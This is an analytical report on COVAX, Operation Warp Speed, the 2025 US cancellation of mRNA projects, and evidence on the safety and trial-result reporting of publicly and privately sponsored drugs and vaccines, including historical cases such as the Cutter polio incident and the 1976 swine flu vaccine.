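COVAX began in April 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine had won approval. Its founders wanted to avoid a repeat of earlier pandemics, when vaccines went mainly to the countries that could pay most. 193 countries took part. Donors paid for the doses of 92 lower-income countries, and the others, known as self-financing participants, were to pay for their own.

Gavi, the WHO and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) led COVAX, and UNICEF handled most of the delivery. CEPI provided the push funding by investing in several vaccine candidates, and it helped to arrange manufacturing in advance. Gavi provided the pull funding by contracting to buy doses. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) reports that seven of the ten vaccines in the COVAX portfolio had gained approval by mid-July 2021, so a poor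 choice of candidates does not explain what went wrong.

CEPI had much less success in expanding production. According to *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), it had too little money to help many more factories learn to make the vaccines, and COVAX had not made this a priority. CEPI also used its contracts with developers to seek fair access for poorer countries. It asked Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute to review how well this had worked and published the review in May 2022 (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, 2022).

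Donors eventually gave more than $12 billion for the 92 lower-income members. Little of it was available in 2020, when rich countries were signing their first contracts, because many donor governments need months to approve spending. Cooper and colleagues could not determine how much this slowed COVAX, since signing earlier might not have brought earlier delivery.

### Doses promised and delivered

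COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. It took until the end of 2023 to get there.

| Members | Target for end of 2021 | Delivered by end of 2021 | Delivered by end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 lower-income members | 950 million | 833 million | almost 1.8 billion |
| Self-financing members | 950 million | about 125 million | over 200 million |
| All | 2 billion | just under 1 billion | 1.98 billion |

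The annual totals for 2021 don't show how late most doses arrived. COVAX delivered its first doses in January and February, which was early for poor countries, since they usually wait years for a new vaccine. But deliveries stayed small and irregular for six months, and most of the year's doses came in the last quarter. Rich countries had administered an average of one dose per person by July.

Cooper and colleagues calculate that COVAX supplied 79% of the doses that reached low-income countries in 2021, compared with 1.3% in the high-income countries that had joined. COVAX also kept a reserve for refugees and other people outside national programs. It had planned to provide 50 million doses from the reserve by the end of 2021 but delivered about 2.5 million, to Iran and Uganda.

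When doses became plentiful in 2022, fewer people wanted them, and many countries were not ready to give them. Gavi had expected other organizations, such as the World Bank, to pay for staff, refrigeration and transport. Gavi itself approved $775 million for this work in June 2021, but little of the money reached countries that year. By the end of 2023, only about 36% of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose.

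### National deals and export bans

The designers of COVAX knew that rich countries would also buy vaccines for themselves, but did not foresee how much they would buy or how quickly. Factories had limited capacity in early 2021, so buyers who signed contracts early got their doses first. Suppose a factory makes 50 million doses a month and rich countries have already ordered 300 million. Even if COVAX raises more money in the meantime, it has to wait until the seventh month for its first dose, unless another buyer gives up its place or the company builds another production line.

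Rich countries had little reason to rely on COVAX, which planned to give every country enough vaccine for 20% of its people before giving any country more. A government that could buy enough for everyone was unlikely to accept that limit. For *I Think From the Beginning, the Ambitions Were Compromised*, Nunes, McKee and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people from global health organizations, universities, charities and industry about how COVAX took shape. They report that its founders first proposed to allocate doses by need, but by September 2020 had sorted countries by income to attract rich members. Some interviewees saw this as a necessary compromise, and others thought it weakened the goal of fair access.

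Rich countries joined COVAX but bought most of their vaccines elsewhere, so COVAX gained little buying power from the concessions it made to them. Cooper and colleagues conclude that including rich and middle-income countries as paying customers partly undermined COVAX's aim of fair access.

Export restrictions were a separate problem. COVAX relied on the Serum Institute as its main supplier for lower-income members, and Gavi and the Gates Foundation had invested in expanding the institute's factories. When India halted vaccine exports, those doses stopped leaving the country, and COVAX's contract with the company gave it no power over the Indian government. A second large supplier in another country would have reduced the damage.

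Donations filled part of the gap. By the end of 2023, COVAX had shipped about 1.05 billion doses it had bought and 926 million donated by governments. Many of the donated doses had been bought by rich countries that turned out not to need them. They arrived later than COVAX's own orders were due, some were close to expiry, and the mRNA vaccines among them often needed special freezers and syringes. Donated doses were welcome in 2021, but COVAX kept accepting them in 2022, when it already had too many, partly to stay on good terms with its donors.

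### Why COVAX's commitment was mostly pooled buying

The pneumococcal scheme offered the same subsidy to any company whose vaccine met the specification. COVAX's "advance market commitment" was mainly a donor fund for buying doses on behalf of 92 countries. Gavi negotiated separate contracts with named companies for set quantities, usually before their vaccines were approved. These contracts were advance purchase agreements, and their strength came from combining the orders of many countries.

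The pneumococcal commitment was meant to solve the hold-up problem, but in 2021 makers of successful COVID-19 vaccines could sell every dose they made. Poorer countries lacked an early claim on scarce doses, not a promise to buy, and a subsidy paid after delivery can't provide that claim.

COVAX's contracts were also weaker commitments than they may appear. More than half of the supply it secured came as options, which gave it the right but not the obligation to buy. Gavi wanted options because donors had not yet sent all the money and nobody knew how much vaccine countries would need. The options later saved COVAX from buying unwanted doses, but a company takes a risk if it builds a factory to fill orders that may never come.

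As demand fell, COVAX negotiated even its firm orders down from 2.2 billion doses to 1.4 billion. This avoided waste, and in some cases the companies had not yet made the doses. But it also came close to changing the deal after the seller had made plans, which an advance market commitment is supposed to prevent. Several people told RTI International that manufacturers might take a future international buyer less seriously as a result.

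The Serum Institute deal was the main exception, because it paid for capacity directly and increased the world's supply. COVAX also obtained the lowest prices on the market for lower-income countries, as expected of a large joint buyer. Neither achievement depended on the subsidy formula at the center of the pneumococcal scheme, so COVAX's record is poor evidence for or against that formula.

### What the evaluations can establish

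Evaluators could compare the pneumococcal vaccine with others that Gavi had introduced without a commitment. These comparisons are imperfect, but they all suggest that the pneumococcal vaccine spread unusually fast, and Boston Consulting Group found that both companies had expanded capacity in response to the contracts. This evidence makes it likely that the commitment increased supply and sped up vaccination, but not that it explains the whole difference in speed. There is no similar case that the commitment sped up research, because the two main vaccines were nearly finished before the scheme began.

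There was only one COVID-19 pandemic, and COVAX operated almost everywhere at once. RTI International's evaluators say they had no clear counterfactual, so they compared COVAX's goals with what happened. They interviewed people involved, reviewed documents, surveyed 133 people in 62 countries and studied six countries in detail. Their scope excluded research, manufacturing and the advance market commitment as a financial instrument. Their report is useful for understanding how COVAX worked, but a future donor can't learn from it whether a different kind of contract would have delivered vaccines sooner.

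In 2022 COVAX's partners gave extra help to 34 countries where fewer than 10% of people had been vaccinated. The share of people in those countries with a full course rose from 3% to 28% by May 2023, while the global share rose from 47% to 66%. The increase was larger in the 34 countries, but they also had far more people left to vaccinate and were getting more doses at the time, so it is hard to tell how much the extra help contributed. The evaluators attribute the gains to many causes.

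Estimates of lives saved have a similar weakness. In modeling that Gavi commissioned, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVAX's doses prevented 2.7 million deaths in lower-income member countries by the end of 2022. Crediting COVAX with saving all of those lives means assuming that no other supplier would have replaced its doses. Almost half of the doses were donations, and governments might have given some of them directly to other countries.

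RTI International also cites models of what would have happened if countries had shared vaccines more evenly. One estimates that about 157,000 more people would have survived if every country had received enough for 20% of its population before any got more, and about 599,000 if the threshold had been 40%. Another estimates that full sharing would have saved 1.3 million lives by the end of 2021. These figures give an idea of how many deaths more equal distribution could have prevented, but they don't show whether national deals did more harm than good, because early orders from rich countries, such as the US contracts under Operation Warp Speed, may also have increased the total supply.

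The evaluators were independent, but the organizations that had run the schemes commissioned their work. Gavi commissioned the evaluations of the pneumococcal commitment and of COVAX's first two years, and all four COVAX partners commissioned the 2025 report. The two COVAX evaluations also shared staff from Itad, a British consultancy. Both still contain plenty of criticism. For example, both found that COVAX had failed to achieve equal access, even though it delivered almost two billion doses to 146 countries, according to Itad's *Lessons from COVAX* (2026).

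### Pools whose richest members can buy alone

Donors to the pneumococcal scheme gave up money but did not have to compete for doses with the children it served. Rich countries already had a vaccine and could pay much higher prices for the newer ones, and GSK and Pfizer had years to expand their factories. COVAX asked rich governments to share vaccines their own voters urgently wanted, and those governments could bypass the scheme at any time by signing their own contracts. The success of the pneumococcal scheme was therefore a poor guide to how rich governments would behave under COVAX.

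Rich countries are likely to stay in a purchasing pool only if it offers them something they can't easily get alone. COVAX offered a choice of several vaccines in case some failed, which was valuable in mid-2020. But a rich country could get the same insurance by contracting with several companies itself, and the insurance was worth much less once the first vaccines succeeded. Countries that couldn't afford their own contracts still needed the pool, but by then it had lost much of the buying power that richer members were supposed to bring.

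One response is to stop relying on rich members as customers. Health Policy Watch's *COVAX, the Global COVID-19 Vaccine Platform, was ‘Too Ambitious’* describes a review that suggested focusing on a smaller group of the poorest countries. Rich countries would then only be donors, so their separate purchases would not disrupt the pool's budget. But the pool would still compete with them for doses. It would need money it could spend on the first day of a pandemic, and contracts with factories in several countries so that one export ban could not stop most of its supply.

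Another response is to limit what rich countries can do alone, for example by having them agree before a crisis to leave part of their manufacturers' output for others. In May 2025, the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted a Pandemic Agreement meant to improve cooperation and access. Nunes and colleagues noted later that year that countries had yet to agree on many of its details. Governments would also have to keep their promise to share when they are short of vaccine at home. India kept doses from a manufacturer that was supplying the world when its own people needed them.

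## Operation Warp Speed and other emergency programs

While COVAX was still raising money in 2020, the United States was paying for vaccines for its own population. The government announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020, and put the departments of Defense and of Health and Human Services (HHS) jointly in charge. The goal was 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. D'Souza and colleagues report that the planners modeled it on the Manhattan Project. That project built large plants for three ways of enriching uranium before anyone had finished testing the methods, because trying them one at a time might have meant losing the race for an atomic bomb.

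### Six vaccines under one command

Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GSK, led the scientific side of Warp Speed, and Army general Gustave Perna ran operations. The Institute for Progress's *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023) describes how the program bypassed normal procedure. Its board could make decisions without White House clearance. Each vaccine had its own team of specialists from government and industry, and every agency except the FDA had to inform the team's leader before dealing with the manufacturer. Officers stationed in the factories told the teams about problems.

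*Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, explains how officials chose the vaccines. They wanted candidates with good early data that could start phase 3 trials between July and November 2020. Manufacturers also had to show that they could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. Officials picked six candidates, two from each of three technologies, so that a flaw in one technology would not make the whole program fail.

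All six vaccines train the immune system to recognize the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter human cells. An mRNA vaccine carries instructions for making the protein, a viral-vector vaccine delivers the instructions inside a harmless virus, and a protein vaccine contains the protein itself. Only the protein technology had a record of licensed vaccines.

| Developer | Technology | Position at the end of January 2021 | Outcome in the United States |
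|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | In use | Authorized December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | In use | Authorized December 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | Phase 3 trials | Authorized 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | Phase 3 trials | Not authorized |
| Novavax | Protein | Phase 3 trials | Authorized 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Phase 3 not yet started | Not authorized |

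### How the program saved time

Vaccine developers usually finish one stage before paying for the next, since each stage is expensive and its results may show that the next is not worth starting. Because the government carried much of the financial risk, companies could overlap the stages. All five companies that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before finishing phase 1. One told GAO that it spent three weeks reviewing its data before moving toward phase 3, a review that might normally have taken six months.

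At least half of the companies also began testing their vaccines in people before completing some animal studies. They relied on results from other vaccines made with the same technology, and one company could draw on more than ten earlier animal safety studies. Every company still gave its vaccine to a small group of people before starting a large trial.

The FDA helped by telling companies early what it would accept. In June 2020 it published guidance on how they could speed up development, including when they could reuse data from similar vaccines. It produced one guidance document in two weeks, which normally takes a year. Officials also got the companies to measure success the same way in their phase 3 trials.

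Large trials also saved time. Researchers can't judge a vaccine until enough participants have caught the disease. Suppose they need 150 cases in the placebo group, and 1% of unvaccinated people fall ill each month. A placebo group of 15,000 would produce those cases in one month, while a group of 1,500 would take ten months. Government money paid for large trials, and infections were common during the pandemic, whereas Butantan's dengue trial had somewhat too few.

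Emergency authorization shortened the follow-up required before the vaccines could be used. The FDA authorized the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines after the companies had followed trial participants for a median of two months, compared with at least six months for a full license. Both vaccines were about 95% effective. The FDA says most side effects appear within six weeks, though neither two months nor six is long enough to reveal every rare harm.

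The government also paid for factories and equipment while trials were still testing whether the vaccines worked, and five of the six companies had begun large-scale production by January 2021.

Officials avoided many of the usual federal purchasing rules by using flexible contracts called other transaction agreements. These covered about $8.8 billion of the roughly $13 billion the government had committed by the end of 2020.

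Every company had an advance purchase agreement, but accounts of the terms differ. According to D'Souza and colleagues, the government promised to pay for each dose once the FDA authorized the vaccine. The Institute for Progress, where two of them work, had written earlier that only Pfizer's agreement required authorization, and that the government had agreed to buy the other companies' doses even without it. If the earlier account is right, the other contracts were partly push funding.

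### Cost, late doses and lives saved

Official accounts put the budget at $18 billion. Two insiders, Robert Kadlec and Paul Mango, have suggested $26 billion to $30 billion.

Pfizer and Moderna completed their trials in ten months, far less than the roughly seven years that a drug typically takes to go from phase 1 to approval. Vaccination began on December 14, 2020. People often compare the ten months with the ten years or more that drug development usually takes, but that comparison is less fair because the longer figure also includes laboratory work done before trials.

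Production was slower than planned. By January 31, 2021, Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million doses, or 32% of the 200 million they were due to supply by the end of March. To meet the deadline, they would have to release 2.3 million doses a day in February and March, up from an average of 1.3 million a day since vaccination began.

By then, shortages of manufacturing capacity and materials limited production more than money did. Most of the world's vaccine factories had already been busy before the pandemic, and too few plants could fill and seal vials. Staff at one factory told GAO that they waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to ship within a week. The government used the Defense Production Act to give 18 supply contracts priority over other orders. It also sped up visas for foreign engineers and lent two factories 16 quality-control staff. The economists who wanted Warp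 Speed to buy much more capacity may therefore have underestimated how hard that capacity would have been to build in 2020.

Estimates of the lives saved vary widely. A study cited by D'Souza and colleagues found that the vaccines prevented 235,000 deaths and 1.6 million hospitalizations in the United States in their first ten months. Tomas Philipson, who advised President Trump during his first term, gives a lower figure in RealClearHealth's *The Truth About Operation Warp Speed*. He compared total deaths before, during and after the pandemic, and estimated that vaccines and drugs together saved almost 100,000 Americans in the first year they were widely available.

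The vaccines were worth the money by either estimate. Using the US government's figure of $11.3 million per life, 235,000 lives are worth $2.7 trillion. Philipson values his smaller number at $371 billion, still 12 times the highest estimate of the program's cost. However, both figures measure the benefit of having vaccines, and some of those vaccines would have arrived without Warp Speed.

### What the program inherited

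The first human trials of COVID-19 vaccines began by the end of March 2020, almost two months before the government announced Operation Warp Speed. Scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence in January. Vaccine developers knew to target the spike protein, and they could build on a decade of publicly funded research into coronaviruses, how to deliver mRNA into cells, and how to keep viral proteins stable.

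Private money had paid for much of the groundwork as well. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who supported the program from the start, points out in Marginal Revolution's *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn’t and Can’t Do* that BioNTech hired the mRNA pioneer Katalin Karikó when she could not get university or government funding. He argues that Warp Speed paid to expand work that people already knew how to do, such as running trials and making vials, and produced no scientific discoveries. He adds that the companies' staff were working with exceptional dedication at the time.

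Tabarrok also thinks the program was lucky. The Sanofi and GSK vaccine failed to arrive in time, and Novavax had modest success at best. Some experts had put the mRNA vaccines' chances of success close to zero. If those vaccines had failed too, the United States would have had to start vaccinating later with the remaining candidates.

The program itself therefore contributed mostly by making vaccines available sooner and in larger quantities. Ahuja and colleagues estimated that if building factories at risk made Warp Speed's capacity available three months sooner, the United States gained $390 billion. With about twice the capacity, which they considered the best amount, the gain would have been $560 billion.

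The three months are an assumption, and nobody has measured how much the program actually sped up the vaccines. But even a much shorter speedup would justify the cost. A gain of $390 billion over three months is about $4.3 billion a day. At that rate, an $18 billion program would pay for itself by bringing the vaccines forward a little over four days, and a $30 billion program by bringing them forward about seven.

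This estimate comes from people who had argued for a larger program. Tabarrok, one of them, told Congress in Mercatus Center's *Vaccinations and the Economic Recovery in 2021* that he and Michael Kremer had recommended spending about $150 billion worldwide on some 18 candidates. But even if the estimate overstates the value of time by a factor of five, Warp Speed would have needed to save only about five weeks to cover its highest estimated cost.

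### Pfizer without push funding

Pfizer turned down the program's development money and agreed only to a contract under which the government would buy its vaccine if the FDA authorized it. Moderna, which used the same technology, took money for both development and production. The FDA authorized both vaccines in December 2020, so Pfizer finished as early as Moderna without US push funding.

Pfizer was large enough to pay for trials and factories itself. Moderna was much smaller and might not have been able to raise enough money in time. Push funding probably did more to provide a second vaccine, and the factories to make it, than to speed up the first. A second manufacturer was valuable because vaccines were in such short supply in early 2021.

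Pfizer's effort also had public support. It benefited from the FDA's early guidance and the same public research as other developers, and its German partner BioNTech received development money from the German government.

It is harder to judge whether Pfizer needed the purchase contract. Tabarrok thinks such contracts mattered because in past outbreaks the disease had sometimes disappeared before a vaccine was ready, leaving companies with no return on their investment. But by the summer of 2020 many rich governments were competing to buy vaccines. Pfizer might well have gone ahead without an American order, and one case isn't enough to settle the question.

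### COVID-19 drugs and tests

Warp Speed's methods were less effective for drugs and tests than for vaccines. The government again backed several candidates at once, coordinated trials, and paid for production before knowing whether the products would work. Each effort also had one scientific and one operational leader, but budgets were smaller and management was looser.

The drug effort began with monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made versions of the proteins the immune system uses against a virus. They were fairly easy to manufacture and could both prevent and treat infection. The government paid companies to make them before the trials had finished, as it did with vaccines. Many of the antibodies stopped working well when the virus changed.

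A related NIH program tested existing and new drugs using nine shared trial designs, so that researchers could compare several drugs with one placebo group. D'Souza and colleagues count four treatments that had received emergency authorization by November 2020. The FDA had already withdrawn one of those authorizations, for hydroxychloroquine, in June because the drug was unlikely to work.

The United States was slower than South Korea to make COVID-19 tests widely available, but an NIH program called RADx later contributed to 32 authorized products and more than 840 million tests.

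For drugs, the state of the science is a plausible explanation. Vaccine developers knew which part of the virus to target, while no drug existed that worked reliably against a whole family of viruses. Such drugs are still at an early stage. In August 2026, BARDA announced that nine teams would receive $2.5 million each to look for compounds against two virus families, which include dengue, Zika and chikungunya (ASPR, *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners*, 2026). The competition is worth $150 million in total, less than 1% of Warp Speed's budget, and it pays out in stages as teams make progress.

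Scientific readiness explains the record on tests less well. The basic technology was familiar, and other countries used it sooner, so the slow start probably had more to do with organization. Drugs and tests also had less money and weaker coordination than vaccines, so comparing the three cannot isolate the effect of scientific readiness.

### Flu and anthrax in the Second World War

The wartime commission that produced a flu vaccine in under two years had a head start because scientists already knew how to isolate, grow and purify the virus. The commission worked out how to manufacture the vaccine in bulk and how to test whether it was safe and effective. Its flu vaccine was the first licensed in the United States.

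The anthrax researchers had no such foundation and failed despite the same urgency. D'Souza and colleagues conclude that a crash program can combine and apply recent science but rarely creates it.

The contrast supports that conclusion better than the COVID-19 comparison does, because both efforts took place in the same country during the same war. But it covers only a few cases, and the historian who chose them, Kendall Hoyt, already knew their outcomes. Hoyt is also one of D'Souza's coauthors, so the history and the theory are not independent.

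Officials also have to judge readiness in advance, which is harder. In 2020, Americans were already receiving mRNA vaccines before the protein vaccine from Sanofi and GSK, two of the most experienced manufacturers in the world, had started phase 3. Developers could adapt mRNA to a new virus quickly by changing the instructions it carried. But a cautious official choosing beforehand might have picked the protein vaccines, because regulators had licensed others of that type.

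For an emergency program, a technology's record of approved products may matter less than how much remains to be discovered. The mRNA developers still had to show that their vaccines worked in people and learn to make them in enormous quantities, and money and coordination can speed up both. The wartime anthrax researchers lacked some of the basic knowledge they needed, which is much harder to gain by a deadline.

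### Dissolution within a year

Warp Speed ended with the change of government in January 2021. According to GAO, officials stopped using the name that month, and Slaoui left in February. The purchases and factory projects continued, and the Biden administration paid the drug company Merck $269 million, for example, to equip its plants to make the Janssen vaccine. But the unusually close coordination faded, and ordinary procedures returned.

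Warp Speed had aimed only at the original form of the virus, which D'Souza and colleagues think was reasonable because a more ambitious target could have delayed the first doses. But when new variants appeared, there was no longer a central team to push a broader vaccine through. The Institute for Progress describes a group developing one whose animal trial was delayed by months because US Customs held up its monkeys, a problem that someone in 2020 would have had the authority to take up with Customs.

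The Second World War research effort broke up in much the same way. Irvin Stewart, the deputy director of the office that coordinated it, recalled that nothing could hold the group together once the pressure of war had lifted. Agencies and companies will suspend their normal rules and work extreme hours for a few months, but not indefinitely. Emergency programs are therefore much better suited to products that are finished when the emergency ends than to products that need regular updates.

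### The mRNA cancellations

Political support for mRNA, the technology behind Warp Speed's greatest success, lasted less than five years. On August 5, 2025, HHS announced it was winding down mRNA vaccine development at the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), its agency for emergency medicines. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million, some of them existing contracts and others proposals that BARDA had not yet funded. A few projects in their final stages could continue, but BARDA would start no new ones.

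The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu." This claim has some basis. By Philipson's account, the COVID-19 vaccines were only about 50% effective at preventing infection with the Delta variant, but they were 96% effective at preventing hospitalization and death, which is the main reason to use them. The cuts also affected vaccines against Marburg virus and Crimean–Congo hemorrhagic fever, which are not respiratory infections.

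Some of this research survived because it had a second funder. Scientific American's *The U.S. Military Is Picking Up mRNA Vaccine Research* describes HDT Bio, a Seattle company that began testing its Crimean–Congo vaccine on people in July 2025. BARDA ordered it to stop in August. Within days the Defense Department, which had been sharing the cost, told the company to restart the trial and promised to fund it through phase 1, though with less money than the two agencies had originally pledged. An inhaled flu treatment project at Emory University had already spent its military funding and was relying on BARDA for the next step. It stalled, and its leader had to seek money from foundations and nonprofits.

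The government's position has since become less consistent. In early 2026 the FDA refused to review an mRNA flu vaccine from Moderna, then reversed that decision a week later. It approved the vaccine for people aged 50 and over on August 5, 2026, exactly a year after the cancellations, according to ABC News' *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA seasonal flu vaccine* (2026). Cameron, in *U.S. approves Moderna's mRNA vaccine for flu*, calls this a sea change for the administration, but Live Science's *The FDA approved a new mRNA vaccine* reports that experts warned the decision did not mean the government was embracing the technology. Approving a finished product is also different from paying to develop new ones. Kennedy still heads the department, and in October 2026 he launched a program to study and report vaccine injuries, according to Alvarado (2026) in *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine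 injury research, reporting*.

Support for medical research in general has held up better. BioCentury's *Spending law a rebuke to proposed White House biomedical cuts* (2026) reports that Congress rejected the proposed cut to the NIH and gave it $48.7 billion for the year, slightly more than before. Congress decides the NIH's total budget, while the health department could end BARDA's mRNA projects on its own.

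Politicians can take pride in an emergency program and still drop the technology it relied on. Trump launched Warp Speed in his first term, and HHS canceled the mRNA projects in his second, so the administration was not rejecting the other party's program. Nor did it turn against mRNA because Warp Speed had failed. Two senior Republican senators were still praising the program in 2025 and argued that it should earn Trump the Nobel Peace Prize.

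A company considering a ten-year vaccine project for the US government now has to allow for a similar reversal before the project ends. A locked fund, like the one in the economists' model of an advance market commitment, could reassure the company, but Congress would have to set aside the full amount years before it knew whether there would be a vaccine to buy.

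## Safety records of publicly backed drugs and vaccines

A government that has paid for a vaccine and promised it to voters may be slow to admit that the vaccine is injuring people. A company that depends on sales of the vaccine has much the same temptation. Researchers have often compared public and private sponsors, but mostly in how they run and report trials. There is very little evidence on whose products harm more patients.

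### Comparing public and private sponsors

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to a direct comparison. It reviews 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other sponsors. Only four papers supplied usable figures on harms. Company-sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report harms results that favored the product, but the margin of error ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the true likelihood could be lower or higher than for other studies. The reviewers rated this evidence as very low in quality, and it covers only what studies reported, which may differ from what happened to patients.

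Company funding seems to affect a study's conclusions more than its data on side effects. In *Is there evidence for biased reporting of published adverse effects data*, Golder and Loke (2008) thought that industry funding might not seriously distort the raw data. But authors with company funding were more likely to call a drug safe, even in studies that found a significant increase in side effects. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* reports that the odds of recommending a new drug were 5.3 times as high in trials with for-profit funding as in those with nonprofit funding. Neither the drugs' benefits nor their adverse events explained the gap.

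Company trials and other trials differ less in the quality of their methods. Lundh and colleagues found that company trials were better at blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who is getting the drug, and found no difference on their other standard measures. *Phase IV Drug Trials With a Canadian Site* covers 864 trials of drugs already on sale. The industry-funded trials were larger but otherwise similar in design.

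Public sponsors do worse than companies at reporting trial results on time. US law requires many trials to post their results on a public registry within a year of finishing. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials due to report by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 40.9% of them on time and for 63.8% overall. US government agencies had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%. Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other sponsors outside industry and government. If one of those other sponsors had a 30% chance of reporting on time, a similar company would have had a 57% chance. However, company trials that missed the deadline were more likely to stay unreported.

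Public funders have also been lax about enforcing the rules for reporting trial results on others. When results go unreported, the next team to test the same drug can miss a known danger. The health department's inspector general audited 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 and 2020 (HHS OIG, *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial...*). According to Endpoints News' *HHS inspector general*, researchers reported results on time for 35 trials, late for 12 and never for 25, and the NIH continued to fund some who had not reported.

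In most narrower samples, too, industry-funded trials posted results more often than other trials. *Trends in clinical research in Saudi Arabia* found posted results for 48% of completed company trials and 4% of others. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, which covers one class of diabetes drugs, found rates of 46.1% with industry funding and 11.2% without. But many trials in these samples were not legally required to report results. Of the 124 diabetes trials that were, 110 had posted them.

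Publicly funded trials do better on other measures. Bruckner, writing for TranspariMED, which campaigns for full reporting of trials, describes a study in which publicly funded trials had more results on the US registry, while company trials had more in journals. An older review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), found that company-funded research was less likely to be published. *Availability of consent forms in ClinicalTrials.gov for industry-sponsored trials* found consent forms, which show what volunteers were told, for 11% of federally funded trials and 0.4% of company trials, largely because a federal rule requires posting them only for federally funded trials.

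Missing results remain common. In March 2026, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials, some of them publicly funded (FDA, 2026). King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) reports that 29.6% of the trials the FDA analyzed had no submitted results.

### Six cases that officials investigated

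Official inquiries and regulators' reviews give a more detailed picture of how publicly backed products have gone wrong.

| Product | Who paid | Who made it | Who judged its safety | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine, 1955 | National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a charity | Cutter Laboratories | A laboratory inside the NIH | 164 people paralyzed, 10 deaths |
| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | US government | Four drug companies | FDA | Roughly 400 extra cases of a paralyzing illness |
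| Fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug, 1993 | NIH and Eli Lilly | Eli Lilly | FDA | Liver failure in 7 of 15 patients, 5 of whom died |
| Adenovirus-based COVID-19 vaccines, 2021 | Governments, CEPI and the companies | AstraZeneca and Janssen | National regulators | Over 400 clotting cases and about 80 deaths in the UK; 60 cases and 9 deaths in the US by early 2022 |
| COVID-19 vaccine ingredients, 2021 | US government and two vaccine companies | Emergent BioSolutions | FDA | No known injuries; close to 400 million doses lost |
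| Ixchiq, a chikungunya vaccine, 2023–2026 | Valneva, CEPI and the EU | Valneva | FDA and other national regulators | 21 hospitalizations and 3 deaths reported by August 2025 |

### Failures in the factory

More than 400,000 children received Jonas Salk's polio vaccine in a trial in 1954. The charity that sponsored the trial ordered $9 million worth of vaccine before it knew the results, an early at-risk investment. The government licensed five manufacturers on April 12, 1955, the day the results came out. Within two weeks, some children who had received vaccine from one of them, Cutter Laboratories in California, began to develop polio.

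Salk's method used formaldehyde to kill the virus. At Cutter, clumps of cell debris shielded some of the virus from the formaldehyde, and about 120,000 doses contained live virus. Many of the people it paralyzed were relatives and neighbors who had caught polio from vaccinated children.

The vaccine's design was sound, but the trial did not show that the batches Cutter made afterward were safe. During the trial, three laboratories tested every batch. After licensing, the government relied mainly on companies' own tests and did not require them to report failed batches. Cutter had thrown away several batches that failed. In 1954, Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, saw monkeys become paralyzed after injections of Cutter's vaccine, but her superiors did not act on her warning. Doctors' reports of paralysis led to a recall on April 27. The government then paused the whole program to recheck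 the other manufacturers and tighten the batch tests.

In 2021, testing caught a manufacturing failure before anyone received the contaminated vaccine. Emergent's Baltimore plant was making ingredients for both the Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines, and material from one contaminated a batch of the other. Tests by Johnson & Johnson, Janssen's parent company, found the problem, and up to 15 million doses went to waste. The FDA had not yet authorized the plant, so nothing made there could go to the American public without the agency's permission. FDA inspectors found poor cleaning and poorly trained staff, and production stopped for about three months.

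The government had been paying to prepare this plant for a pandemic since 2012, and in 2020 it gave Emergent a contract worth $628 million. Investigators for two committees of the House of Representatives reported in 2022 that officials and customers had known of serious weaknesses before large-scale production began. Regulators protected patients, but the officials who chose and supervised the contractor did much less to protect the vaccine supply. Because they relied on one plant for two similar products, a single mistake could hold up both.

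### Vaccinating against a pandemic that never came

In early 1976, a new swine flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and Congress provided $135 million to vaccinate the entire country. About 45 million people received the vaccine in ten weeks, but the virus never spread beyond the base.

In November, a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Officials looked for more cases and stopped the campaign on December 16. The vaccine had caused just under one extra case per 100,000 people. That would have been a small risk to accept in a pandemic, but no one was catching swine flu.

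Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the program for the health secretary in 1978. They criticized officials for treating making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision, and for not planning when they would reconsider. The government could have paid for fast production and stored the doses until the virus reappeared, which would have risked only money. Instead, it rushed to vaccinate millions of people, exposing them to a side effect for no benefit.

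### What trials can detect

The earlier trials of the swine flu vaccine, with several thousand volunteers, had almost no chance of revealing a harm this rare. If a harm affects one person in N, about 3N people have to receive the product for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. For the swine flu vaccine, that means roughly 300,000 people. Most trials that support a new drug's approval have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to a study described by Medical Xpress (2017). Even a trial that gave the drug to 1,000 patients could reliably reveal only harms that affect at least one patient in about 330.

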